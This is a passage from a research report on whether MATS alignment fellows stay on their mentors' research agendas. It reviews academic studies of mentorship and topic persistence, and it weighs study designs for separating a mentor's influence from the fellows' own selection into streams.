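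Trainees counted as having continued in academic research if they went on to train at least one student or postdoc of their own. About 60% did not. Those who did had written papers more similar to the work of both their mentors, and the two mentors' work tended to be less alike. The trainees most likely to continue had therefore combined two different lines of research. Similarity to the postdoc mentor's work was a better predictor than similarity to the doctoral mentor's, which added too little to the full statistical model to be worth keeping.

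*A genealogical approach to academic success* (Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck, 2020) covers over 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related parts of physics and chemistry. Among them, having supervisors with different expertise raised both the chance of later training many students and the chance of training none.

A fellow who takes an idea from MATS to a PhD supervisor in another area may be doing much the same as the successful trainees in Liénard's study. Under most definitions of agenda persistence, that fellow would count as having left the agenda, even though the mentor's work still shaped their research.

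Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, seem at first to have found the opposite of Liénard's result. They followed 37,157 mentors and protégés in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics between 1960 and 2017, and measured how much each protégé's topics differed from the mentor's. Protégés with more distant topics were more likely to win scientific prizes and to enter the US National Academy of Sciences. Those who wrote a larger share of their papers with the mentor were less likely to do either.

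The two results are compatible because they concern different career stages and kinds of success. Liénard and colleagues measured similarity during training and looked at whether trainees stayed in academic research. Ma and colleagues looked at the protégé's wider body of work and at honors that few scientists receive. Staying close to a mentor's topic could help someone get a first permanent job but hold them back later.

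It is less clear that moving away causes the success. Ma and colleagues matched mentors who would later win prizes with similar mentors who wouldn't, but they did this to test the effect of the mentor. Topic distance was only one of the other variables in the model. Scientists who are already doing well have more money and freedom to start something new, so success may produce some of the distance.

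The same paper mentions an older study in which 62 highly productive mentors named their most successful protégés. The mentors overwhelmingly picked people whose careers were essentially identical to their own. If AI safety mentors do the same, asking them how their former fellows are doing would make staying on the mentor's agenda look more common and more successful than it is.

*The independence paradox in scientific careers* (Xing, Sun and colleagues, 2024), the newest of these studies, follows topics over whole careers in over 500,000 mentor–mentee pairs in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. For each pair, the study took all papers by either person, linked any two that a later paper cited together, and counted each cluster of at least ten papers as a topic. If a mentee published on four topics and the mentor had published on two of them, half the mentee's topics were new.

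They also calculated an overall distance for each pair, which is the average number of links on the shortest path from a mentee's paper to a mentor's paper. If the mentee and mentor each have two papers, and the four paths between them are one, one, two and four links long, the distance is two. As a check, they repeated the analysis with a measure based on the text of titles and abstracts instead of citations.

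Very few mentees worked only on new topics. Most mentees in the top 20% by citations combined some of the mentor's topics with some of their own, and this group was less likely than other mentees to work only on the mentor's. In the first ten years of their careers, mentees earned about as many citations from the mentor's main topics as from the mentor's side interests. After that, the side interests earned them more, and after about 20 years new topics also earned them more than the mentor's main topics. Citations were highest at a moderate distance from the mentor's topics and declined as the distance grew or shrank.

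This is the best available evidence on how trainees drift away from a mentor's topics, but the method makes complete departures look rarer than they are. It counts a coauthored paper as both the mentor's and the mentee's, so anyone who published their doctoral work with their mentor will usually share at least one topic with them, whatever they work on for the next 30 years. The method also treats a topic as the mentor's if the mentor ever published on it, even if the mentee published on it first. That would matter for a pair like Nanda and Conmy, who may have influenced each other.

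Xing and colleagues also included only scientists with at least 20 papers, and their analysis of whole careers required a first paper before 1990. They acknowledge that they can't count people who tried to become independent early and then left academia. If there were many such people, moving away from a mentor is riskier than these results suggest.

### How soon trainees stop publishing with their advisor

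Computer science is closer to AI safety, and the best evidence there concerns co-authorship. Rosenfeld and Maksimov (2022), in *Should Young Computer Scientists Stop Collaborating with their Doctoral Advisors?*, studied 3,401 people who had published for at least five years after their PhD. They calculated the share of each person's papers co-authored with their former advisor in each year, then used a clustering algorithm to group people with similar patterns.

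| Pattern after the PhD | People followed for 5 years (3,401) | People followed for 10 years (993) |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped publishing with the advisor almost at once | 57.3% | 60.3% |
| Stopped gradually, over about five years | 34.0% | 36.7% |
| Continued to publish with the advisor heavily | 8.7% | 3.0% |

More than nine in ten had therefore stopped working with their mentor, or were on their way to stopping, within five years. Of the five meanings of staying, this measures whether people still work with the mentor, and it is weak evidence about whether they keep the topic. A computer scientist can stop writing papers with an advisor and still spend the next decade on the advisor's problem. But the figure does show that the working relationship usually ends quickly, even after several years of training.

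The people who stopped at once had already been more independent during the PhD, when they wrote 49% of their papers with the advisor, compared with 69% for those who continued. They also had higher citation counts afterward. The people who continued tended to have more successful advisors, perhaps because successful advisors are worth staying close to, or because former students who keep contributing papers add to an advisor's success.

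Some joint papers after graduation only finish or extend work from the PhD. The study grew out of Rosenfeld's experience of publishing a few papers with his doctoral advisor after starting a faculty job. They were mostly "lingering" PhD results or direct extensions of them, and his department chair reprimanded him because continued collaboration could harm his career. A MATS fellow who finishes a program paper during the extension is in a similar position, although nobody at MATS is likely to object.

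### A cancer research program that followed its alumni

The US National Cancer Institute has published an evaluation much closer to what an AI safety program could do. Its Cancer Prevention Fellowship Program takes 10 to 15 researchers a year for up to four years of postdoctoral training. Fellows do research under a mentor, and most also earn a master's degree in public health.

Faupel-Badger, Nelson and colleagues (2015), in *Independent Association of Postdoctoral Training with Subsequent Careers in Cancer Prevention*, surveyed former fellows of a cancer prevention program and applicants it had interviewed but rejected. Everyone in the analysis had finished a postdoc somewhere by 2011 and had a job in 2014. Of the 119 alumni, 52.1% spent most of their working time on cancer prevention, compared with 15.3% of the 85 rejected applicants. After adjustment for differences such as age, discipline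 and type of employer, the alumni's odds were roughly five times as high, though the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 13).

The institute repeated the survey in 2024. Sherrer, Faupel-Badger and colleagues (2026), in *Outcomes of the NCI cancer prevention fellowship program in training multidisciplinary public health…*, report that alumni were about as likely to be in the field as ten years earlier, but that the gap between the groups had narrowed:

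| | Alumni, 2014 | Applicants, 2014 | Alumni, 2024 | Applicants, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do any cancer prevention work | 88% | 55% | 88% | 59% |
| Spend most of their time on it | 52% | 15% | 49% | 31% |
| Response rate | 59% | 43% | 72% | 16% |

The narrower gap in 2024 may not mean much. Only 52 applicants replied, and those who had done well or stayed in the field were probably the most willing to answer. The applicant group also included some people who had turned the program down.

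In the first two rows, retention among the same alumni is 88% if any work in the field counts, but only about half if it has to be their main work. MATS's 75% figure could depend just as heavily on how much work it requires to count someone as retained.

Respondents classified their own work, and Faupel-Badger and colleagues acknowledge that the program may have taught its fellows to see more of what they do as cancer prevention. The same could happen in AI safety, where someone who has spent a summer among safety researchers might describe an ordinary machine learning job as safety work.

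Few of the alumni who left the field did so for lack of a suitable job. Of the 14 who had left by 2014, half said they had found a better opportunity elsewhere, and about 29% said no suitable job was available. Among the 38 applicants outside the field, the most common reason was a change of interests (58%, compared with 14% of the alumni). In the 2024 survey, a better opportunity was the most common reason in both groups, according to *Outcomes of the NCI cancer prevention fellowship program* (Sherrer, Faupel-Badger and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper on mentorship.

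All of this measures retention in the field, so a fellow who studied smoking under one mentor and now works on cancer screening would count as having stayed. The institute came closest to asking about the mentor's topic when it asked alumni how the program had helped them. At least 70% rated it very or extremely beneficial to their knowledge, their skills and most aspects of managing research, but fewer than 70% did so for the specific direction of their research. Over 80% gave it one of those ratings for help in getting their first job afterward.

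The published results don't give a separate figure for research direction, so it may have been only slightly below 70%. Still, these people had spent years with a mentor, and they were more confident that the program had given them skills and a job than that it had set their research direction. The 2025 MATS survey suggests the same pattern, since respondents most often credited the program with skills, a stronger résumé and connections.

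### What it costs to change topic

A researcher who leaves a topic gives up some of their expertise, their reputation among people who know their work, and contacts who could offer jobs or collaborations. These losses can keep researchers on a topic even when a more interesting one comes along.

Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, found that the further a paper departs from its author's earlier work, the less impact it tends to have. The penalty appeared across fields, career stages and funding levels. An anonymous evaluator of the earlier working paper praised the data but thought the benefits of pivoting deserved more attention (*Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"*, 2025). The evaluator also suggested that the timing of rewards could explain some of the penalty. This seems plausible, because a researcher's first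 paper on a new topic might do poorly and still lead to better ones.

Specialists also get more citations. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* compares the same researchers at different times and finds that a one-standard-deviation increase in specialization goes with 25.7% more impact. The reward is largest early in a career, but the specialty doesn't have to be the mentor's topic, as Hoogland's years on developmental interpretability show.

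In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used data from the US National Institutes of Health to estimate how scientists respond to grants for particular topics, and found that even a small change of direction required substantial funding. According to a 2018 version of the abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), moving a scientist by one standard deviation, which Myers considered a small difference, took a four-fold increase in funds, or about $1 million extra a year.

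That price probably doesn't apply to fellows. An established biomedical scientist has staff, equipment and unfinished projects suited to the current topic, while a fellow has a few months of code and perhaps a paper. A fellow who takes a job on another agenda also gets a salary, computing power and colleagues who already know the subject, whereas a scientist who wins a grant on a new topic has to build most of this.

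The best evidence on people starting a research career comes from *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed 171,347 PhD applications to one large American university. It used the text of published abstracts to estimate how far each applicant's previous subject was from the new one. In 38.5% of applications, the program was in a different subject from the applicant's last degree.

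With grades and other characteristics held constant, the average change of subject also lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a baseline of 15%. Among those who enrolled, it lowered the rate of graduation at any given time by 10.7%. But the students who changed subject published about as much as the others and were cited about as often. So the penalty that Hill and colleagues found for new directions didn't clearly appear among these students, perhaps because they had less expertise and reputation to lose.

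A reference from someone who has published in the new subject may reduce this penalty. The estimated penalty was about three quarters smaller for applicants who had one, although the difference was not statistically significant with the main measure of distance. This is a further reason to think that a mentor's reference helps fellows most with jobs close to the mentor's agenda. A second reference from someone in another area could make it easier to move there.

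Most changes between AI safety agendas are also smaller than a change of academic subject. A fellow who moves from interpretability to control still runs experiments on language models, often with the same tools. That move probably takes closer to a few months of reading than an extra year of a PhD.

### Why fellows may behave differently

The biggest difference from alignment programs is the length of training. In Rosenfeld and Maksimov's data, the median PhD took four years, and Liénard and colleagues found that the average life sciences postdoc had grown to 4.1 years by 2015. A MATS fellow spends about three months on the mentor's agenda, or about 15 months with the longest extension.

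A closer academic equivalent might be a lab rotation, in which a new PhD student spends a couple of months in one research group before choosing an advisor. Many fellows later have a PhD supervisor or manager with far more time to shape their interests. This suggests that fellows will leave their mentor's agenda sooner and more often than doctoral students leave their advisor's topic. But fellows can also choose their mentor more narrowly than some students do, by applying to a particular stream because they already like its agenda, which would keep more of them on it.

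AI safety is also much younger than chemistry or physics. A chemist with a 30-year career has had time to develop side interests as well as main topics, and Xing and colleagues found that the most successful mentees often began with the side interests. Many AI safety mentors have been in the field for only a few years and may have just one or two agendas, so a fellow who wants some independence may have to leave the mentor's research altogether.

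*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) covers machine learning during the rise of deep learning. After 2013, researchers who persisted with their lines of work published more but had less impact. This loss of impact grew gradually over the decade. Previously successful scientists and large, long-standing teams were slower to adapt, partly because their old research still produced papers.

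That is the reverse of the usual pivot penalty, and AI safety resembles machine learning in the 2010s more than chemistry. A fellow who kept working on sparse autoencoders after Nanda's team moved on could probably have kept publishing for some time. When methods change this quickly, penalties measured in slower fields probably overstate what a fellow loses by switching topics, and they leave out what a fellow may lose by staying.

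Universities expect a new professor to develop an independent research program, and hiring committees may mark down someone who seems to be an extension of their advisor. This is probably one reason so many computer scientists stop publishing with their advisors almost at once. AI companies don't require this independence, and may hire a fellow precisely because they work well with the mentor, then move both of them to a new topic. Academic trainees often keep part of the topic but stop working with the advisor, whereas Treutlein and McDougall ended up working with their mentor again on a different agenda.

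This also makes co-authorship a poor measure of whether alumni at companies still work with their mentor. Two people on the same team might publish nothing together because the company keeps the work private, or they might both be on a paper with dozens of authors despite having hardly spoken.

Most of the academic methods need more papers than fellows have written. Xing and colleagues required 20 papers per person, while the median alum of MATS's winter 2023–24 cohort had one. Citation networks also take years to fill in, and a new agenda may not have enough papers to form a cluster. Comparing the text of abstracts, as Liénard and colleagues did, would work sooner. Someone could try it on the papers in the MATS publication tracker if they also knew each person's mentor.

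## What a persistence rate says about a mentor's influence

Suppose 60% of a mentor's former fellows still worked on the mentor's agenda two years later. That rate alone can't establish that the mentor shaped their interests. A mentor's influence on a fellow is the difference between what the fellow works on and what the same person would have worked on without that mentor. A persistence rate measures only what fellows actually do. Nobody can observe what they would have done otherwise, so any estimate has to come from people who resemble them.

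"Without that mentor" is also ambiguous, because it could mean that the fellow missed the program altogether or joined it under someone else. If any interpretability mentor would have kept a fellow in interpretability, the program influenced the fellow's direction but the particular mentor didn't. A funder deciding whether to pay for a program needs to know the program's effect, while one deciding which agendas should get more streams needs to know the mentor's.

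### Why fellows might have stayed anyway

Many fellows were heading for the field before they had a mentor. MATS asked the winter 2023–24 cohort what they might otherwise have done that winter, and allowed several answers. The figure was 24% for independent alignment research without a mentor and 21% for a job at a technology company outside alignment. These answers, and some alumni's willingness to take part unpaid, reflect interest in the field as a whole, but someone willing to do research alone or unpaid has probably thought about a topic too.

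Mentors then choose among the applicants, partly by how well they already fit. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* models which applicants the streams ranked in summer 2026, using predictors that include a research-skills score. MATS lowers this score for people whose experience is far from a stream's subject. With the other scores held equal, an applicant one standard deviation higher on it had about 2.2 times the odds of being ranked by an interpretability stream, compared with about 1.3 times for AI control and oversight and 1.1 times for evaluations of dangerous capabilities. The score reflects skill as well as fit. Still, if interpretability alumni turned out to stay in their area more often than evaluations alumni, stricter selection would be an obvious explanation.

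Applicants' views also matter. MATS scored applicants on what it calls the "alignment" of their theories of change (their accounts of how a piece of work would lead to safer AI), presumably meaning alignment with its own aims. According to MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, streams ranked applicants in the top fifth on this score about four times as often as those in the bottom fifth. The amount of AI safety experience applicants listed made much less difference.

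On the other hand, few applicants seem to have been set on one area. In summer 2026, 604 people applied to at least one interpretability stream, 699 to one on dangerous capabilities and 627 to one on control or oversight. These figures add up to 1,930, but only 804 or 1,059 people reached this stage, depending on which of MATS's analyses is right. A typical applicant therefore seems to have tried about two of the three areas, though one stream counted in two areas inflates the total slightly. Some applicants were probably trying to improve their chances of getting in, but a good number of fellows could easily have ended up in a different area, which leaves mentors room to influence them.

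Extensions and jobs can keep fellows on a project whatever they think of it. If the mentor's endorsement won the extension, or a reference led to a job on the same agenda, the fellow would be doing something else without the mentor. That counts as influence under the definition above, even if the mentor didn't change the fellow's views. The mentor had no such influence if a funder would have paid for the same project under any supervisor.

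### Allowing for an area's popularity

A high persistence rate is less impressive in an area that attracts many newcomers anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of a stream's alumni stay in its area, and that 40% of comparable newcomers enter the area without the stream. The excess over chance is:

(0.60 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.33

Of 100 alumni, 40 would have been in the area anyway. If all 40 are there, the other 20 who stayed must come from the remaining 60, so the stream drew in a third of the people it could have drawn in.

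This assumes that the stream discouraged nobody. Suppose instead that 10 of the 40 found out during the program that they disliked the work, and left the area. Then 30 of the other 60 must have stayed to bring the total back to 60. The stream would have changed the direction of 40 people, 30 toward the area and 10 away from it, but the net change would still be 20.

The result is also very sensitive to the baseline:

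| Comparable newcomers who enter the area anyway | Excess if 60% of alumni stay |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.50 |
| 40% | 0.33 |
| 55% | 0.11 |
| 60% | 0 |

It is hard to decide who is comparable. Interpretability made up 44% of the fellows' research in winter 2023–24, so a baseline from a whole MATS cohort of that period might be close to 40%. But people who apply to interpretability streams are more likely than other fellows to end up in interpretability, whether or not they get a place. A baseline from those applicants would be fairer and would leave a smaller excess over the baseline.

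Usually, very few newcomers would take up any single agenda without the mentor's stream. If 15% of alumni stay on an agenda that 1% of comparable newcomers would have taken up, the stream may have added 14 people for every 100 alumni. If 60% stay in an area that 55% would have entered anyway, the stream may have added only five, so the 15% rate is better evidence of influence than the 60% rate.

### What a low rate can miss

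Fellows can leave their mentor's agenda and still keep much of what they gained from the mentor. Someone who learned in an interpretability stream to test every clever technique against a simple one can do the same in AI control. The mentor's contacts and taste in problems may still help too.

A mentor can also influence fellows by explaining why the agenda is failing. If every fellow moves to something better as a result, persistence is zero even though the mentor's influence is large. Persistence may also understate the influence of a mentor whose fellows follow them to a new agenda, as Treutlein and McDougall did.

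Many of the mentees that Xing and colleagues studied benefited from their mentor's side interests. These interests can complicate the count, because a fellow who takes one up has left the mentored agenda but is still working on something that interests the mentor.

Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness (2019), in *Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research*, found an influence on research style that a count of topics could easily miss. They studied a program that brought recent medical graduates to the US National Institutes of Health for two to three years of supervised research. Attending also satisfied the draft during the Vietnam War, so many doctors applied who would not otherwise have considered research. The study covers 3,075 men who applied and had an interview between 1965 and 1975, and compares those who attended with those who passed a first screen but didn't get in, after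 adjusting for measured differences between them.

Azoulay and colleagues report in a later version of the abstract that participants were twice as likely to choose a research-focused position after their training, and considerably less likely to switch to purely clinical work later. Participants also kept a "translational" style of research, which moves back and forth between patients and the laboratory. A doctor could take that style from infectious disease to cancer, and a study of topics would show only the change of field.

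This is evidence about a whole institution, where trainees stayed much longer than MATS fellows do, and colleagues may have influenced them as much as supervisors did. The study is also more convincing than a similar one in AI safety would be, because many of the doctors wanted to avoid the Vietnam draft more than they wanted to do research, whereas nearly everyone who applies to MATS already wants to work on AI safety.

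### How researchers have separated matching from influence

Liu, Stuart and Azoulay (2017) faced the same problem when studying patents in *Social Influence Given (Partially) Deliberate Matching*. Young biomedical scientists whose advisers held patents might patent because their advisers had passed on an interest in commercial science, or because they already had commercial ambitions and had picked advisers who shared them.

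They started from the idea that people choose each other on the few things that matter most to the relationship. A young scientist might pick an adviser for their scientific field and only later learn that the lab files a lot of patents. Any match on traits that didn't drive the choice, such as patenting, is accidental, so a later resemblance in those traits is more likely to be influence.

They used two statistical methods to account for the matching that remained. One gives more weight to people who were less likely to have the adviser they had. In an invented example from AI safety, 80 of 100 applicants with a background in interpretability get an interpretability mentor, as do 20 of 100 applicants without one. A simple comparison of fellows with and without an interpretability mentor would largely reflect this difference in background. To remove it, the method counts each of the 80 as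 1.25 people and each of the 20 as five, so that the fellows with an interpretability mentor represent 100 people of each kind. The same procedure rebalances the fellows with other mentors. The method can balance only what somebody has measured.

The other method, an instrumental variable, can account for unmeasured differences. It requires a factor that affects which adviser people get but is otherwise unrelated to whether they later patent. Any difference in later patenting associated with that factor must then have come through the adviser.

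Using both methods and supporting qualitative evidence, Liu and colleagues concluded that advisers passed on their orientation toward commercial science. This makes it more plausible that AI safety mentors influence their fellows, but the finding doesn't carry over easily to research agendas, because most MATS applicants choose a stream for its agenda. Mentors' influence should therefore be easier to detect in things that applicants rarely consider when choosing a stream, such as whether to publish early or whether to work for an AI company.

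A mentor's later change of agenda would also make a good test of influence. Fellows who joined Neel Nanda's stream in 2023 could not have chosen it for an approach he announced in late 2025. If they took up that approach more often than former fellows from other interpretability streams, their original choice of topic would not explain the difference. But they might have chosen Nanda because they shared his generally practical outlook, which could then have led them all to the new approach. Some of them also helped write the announcement.

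Random assignment avoids most of these problems. *Social Influence in Career Choice* (Eesley and Wang) randomly assigned students in an entrepreneurship class to a mentor who was an entrepreneur or to one who wasn't. Students with an entrepreneur as a mentor were more likely to go into entrepreneurial careers, particularly if their parents had not been entrepreneurs. Mentors can therefore change what people do, and they may have the most effect on those who know the work least. If the same is true in AI safety, a mentor's influence would be clearest among fellows who arrive with little experience in the mentor's area, and an average over all fellows would hide how they differ from the rest.

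MATS would struggle to assign all its fellows to mentors at random, because mentors volunteer their time and choose whom to work with. But a mentor who can't decide between the last two applicants could flip a coin, and over several years this would produce a useful number of random assignments.

### Near-miss applicants

The most practical comparison group is applicants who almost got in. The evaluation of the cancer prevention program used rejected applicants this way, but none of the alignment programs in Thomas-Walters's audit had published such a comparison.

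Suppose that a year later, 60% of placed fellows and 45% of near-miss applicants work in a given area. The estimated effect of placement is then 15 percentage points. That is the effect of the whole program, because near-miss applicants went without the mentor, the stipend, the other fellows and the chance of an extension. A year is also early to measure persistence, because some fellows would still be in an extension.

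The estimate depends on three assumptions. First, fellows and near-miss applicants must have been equally likely to enter the area without the program, which is doubtful if mentors chose between them by how keen they were on the agenda. Second, whoever does the follow-up must find the same share of each group and classify everyone's work by the same rule. Third, one person's placement must not change what another person does. If there are 10 jobs in the area and fellows take most of them, the program pushes near-miss applicants out, and part of the 15-point difference comes from fellows taking jobs that near-miss applicants would otherwise have had.

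A comparison with near-miss applicants also requires them to stay out of the program, and many don't. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26% of applicants in summer 2026 had applied before. Repeat applicants made up 86 of the 188 ranked applicants who answered that question (46%). Removing people who got in later would leave only the less persistent or less able ones, so it is better to keep everyone in the group the original decision put them in and adjust the result for later admissions.

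The adjustment divides the difference in outcomes by the difference in placement. In summer 2026, 126 people received offers and 108 accepted (86%). If 25% of the people on the waitlist got into a later cohort, the share placed by MATS would differ by 61 points between those with offers and those on the waitlist, not by 100. If the share working in the area differed by 15 points, the effect of placement itself would be 15 / 0.61, or about 25 points. This works only if neither the offer nor the rejection has an effect of its own, such as a rejection discouraging people from the area.

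MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the numbers available for such a study:

| Stage, summer 2026 | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Reached the stage where streams review applications | 804 | 36.5% |
| At least one stream ranked them | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |
| Went on the waitlist | 63 | 2.9% |

The 63 people on the waitlist are a good comparison group because a mentor had put each of them on a list, but there are too few of them for a precise estimate. If 60% of the 126 and 45% of the 63 ended up in the area, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about zero to 30 points. A study of one cohort would have roughly an even chance of detecting a true effect of 15 points, and a study of two such cohorts would have about an 80% chance.

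The estimate would be even less precise for a single research area. Interpretability streams ranked only 41 people. If two thirds of them received offers, as in the whole cohort, the margin of error would be more than 30 points in each direction. Most individual mentors would have too few people to compare, because the 63 people on the waitlist average fewer than two for each of the 34 streams in MATS's analysis of research areas. Nanda's stream is again the exception, because about 24 people per cohort finish the exploration phase and don't continue to the research phase, so a few cohorts would provide a usable group. But those people have already had five weeks of exposure to Nanda's approach, so the comparison would measure only what the research phase adds.

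A study could be more convincing if it compared people just above and just below a fixed score, since a small difference in score is mostly luck. MATS has such a cutoff, a central score that largely decides which empirical applicants the streams get to see. But people who barely pass it almost never get in. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that streams ranked none of the 14 lowest-scoring people who had passed in the normal way. MATS also let through a further 118 applicants as exceptions, and streams ranked 11% of them. Falling just short of the cutoff therefore barely changes an applicant's chance of placement, so comparing people on either side of it could reveal hardly anything about the effect of placement.

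After the cutoff, streams don't use a common score to make offers. MATS found a median correlation of only about 0.20 between the central score and a stream's own ranking, and in some streams the correlation was negative. A researcher would have to compare neighboring applicants on each stream's list and then combine the results.

MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery* reports that in three earlier cohorts, a standardized coding test predicted who got in but had almost no relation to how mentors later rated the fellows. The weak relation to ratings isn't enough to make the test a valid instrumental variable for admission, because coding skill probably affects which jobs people can get, and therefore which agenda they work on, whether or not they were admitted.

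Summer 2026 was the first round with a central review and has the best records, but its fellows won't reach the two-year mark until 2028. MATS has application data going back to summer 2024, and that cohort has already reached two years. Each stream reviewed its own applicants then, so a researcher would need the streams' old shortlists to find the applicants who were nearly accepted.

### Second choices and mentors who withdrew

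Comparing fellows with near-miss applicants can show the program's effect, but comparing fellows with each other is better for isolating the mentor's. Fellows who didn't get their first choice are especially useful because their earlier preference can differ from their mentor's agenda. If they later return to their first choice, their prior interest was probably the stronger influence. If they stay with the agenda they were given, the program had some effect on them, through the mentor or through the project and its funding.

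According to MATS, 50 of the 108 people who accepted its offers in summer 2026 joined a stream they had ranked below their first choice. Many of them may have listed several streams in the same area, in which case their later work could help show a mentor's influence on their agenda but not on their area. If half had a first choice in another area, only 25 people could be used to study influence on area. If 40% of those 25 stayed in their mentor's area, the estimate would have a margin of error of about 19 percentage points.

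These fellows also differ from the rest in that their first-choice mentor turned them down or preferred someone else, perhaps because they were a poor fit for that agenda. Poor fit would also make them less likely to return to it later, which would overstate the second mentor's influence. Preference lists may not reflect interest in a topic, since applicants also care about a mentor's reputation and their own chances of being accepted.

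A fairer comparison would follow two people who both ranked stream A first and stream B second, one of whom got A and the other B. Because they stated the same preferences, a later difference between them is more likely to come from the placement. With over 30 streams and about 100 fellows, one cohort would contain few such pairs, so MATS would have to group streams by area or collect pairs over several years.

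Mentor withdrawals provide a cleaner natural experiment. Three streams dropped out before or during the summer 2026 round, presumably for reasons that had little to do with the individual applicants. A researcher could compare people who had hoped to join those streams, and so lost the chance to work with those mentors, with people who had applied to similar streams that went ahead.

When a mentor withdraws from a program, comparing the people who applied to their stream with other applicants reveals little about the mentor's influence, because most of them would not have got in anyway. Suppose 60 people applied to a stream that would have taken two. Even if the mentor would have kept both on an agenda they otherwise dropped, the withdrawal changes the outcome for only about 3% of the applicants. The comparison is more useful if the mentor withdraws after choosing fellows, because then the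 people affected are known, though there might be only one or two of them. The reason for the withdrawal also matters, because a mentor who leaves when the agenda stops looking promising may discourage applicants who hear about it from pursuing that agenda.

### Comparing topics before and after

A researcher could also measure how much each fellow's research focus changed by classifying what they worked on before the program, during it and at a fixed time afterward. They could then compare fellows from one stream with the rest of the cohort. Suppose the share working on evaluations rises from 20% to 50% among fellows with an evaluations mentor, and from 20% to 35% among other fellows. The area's growing popularity accounts for 15 points of the 30-point rise, and the mentor and whatever else came with the placement account for the other 15.

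That calculation assumes both groups would have moved toward evaluations at the same rate without their mentors, but starting from the same 20% doesn't guarantee this. A fellow with no papers on evaluations may have applied to an evaluations stream because they had already decided to switch. Their publications would then make it look as if they decided only after joining the mentor.

MATS's publication tracker would supply many of the later papers. The people classifying them should not know which mentor each alum had, since it is easy to see a resemblance when looking for one. Two people should classify each paper independently, because the boundaries between agendas are unclear. Alumni who haven't published would need a follow-up through their employer's website or a short questionnaire. Otherwise the study would mainly cover people whose jobs allow them to publish.

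Applications record earlier interests better than papers do, since many newcomers have no papers. In summer 2026, applicants could name streams that interested them on the first form. Among 538 people in three of the tracks who reached the final stage, only 52 left this blank, so MATS knows what about 90% of them wanted before they had dealt with any mentor. The analysis behind these figures recommends making the question even more optional or dropping it for most applicants, because it did little to help matching. In the winter 2027 round, MATS let empirical applicants choose streams only after the standardized assessments. It therefore has no early record of interests for those who failed the assessments, but the choices it does have still predate any interview with a mentor.
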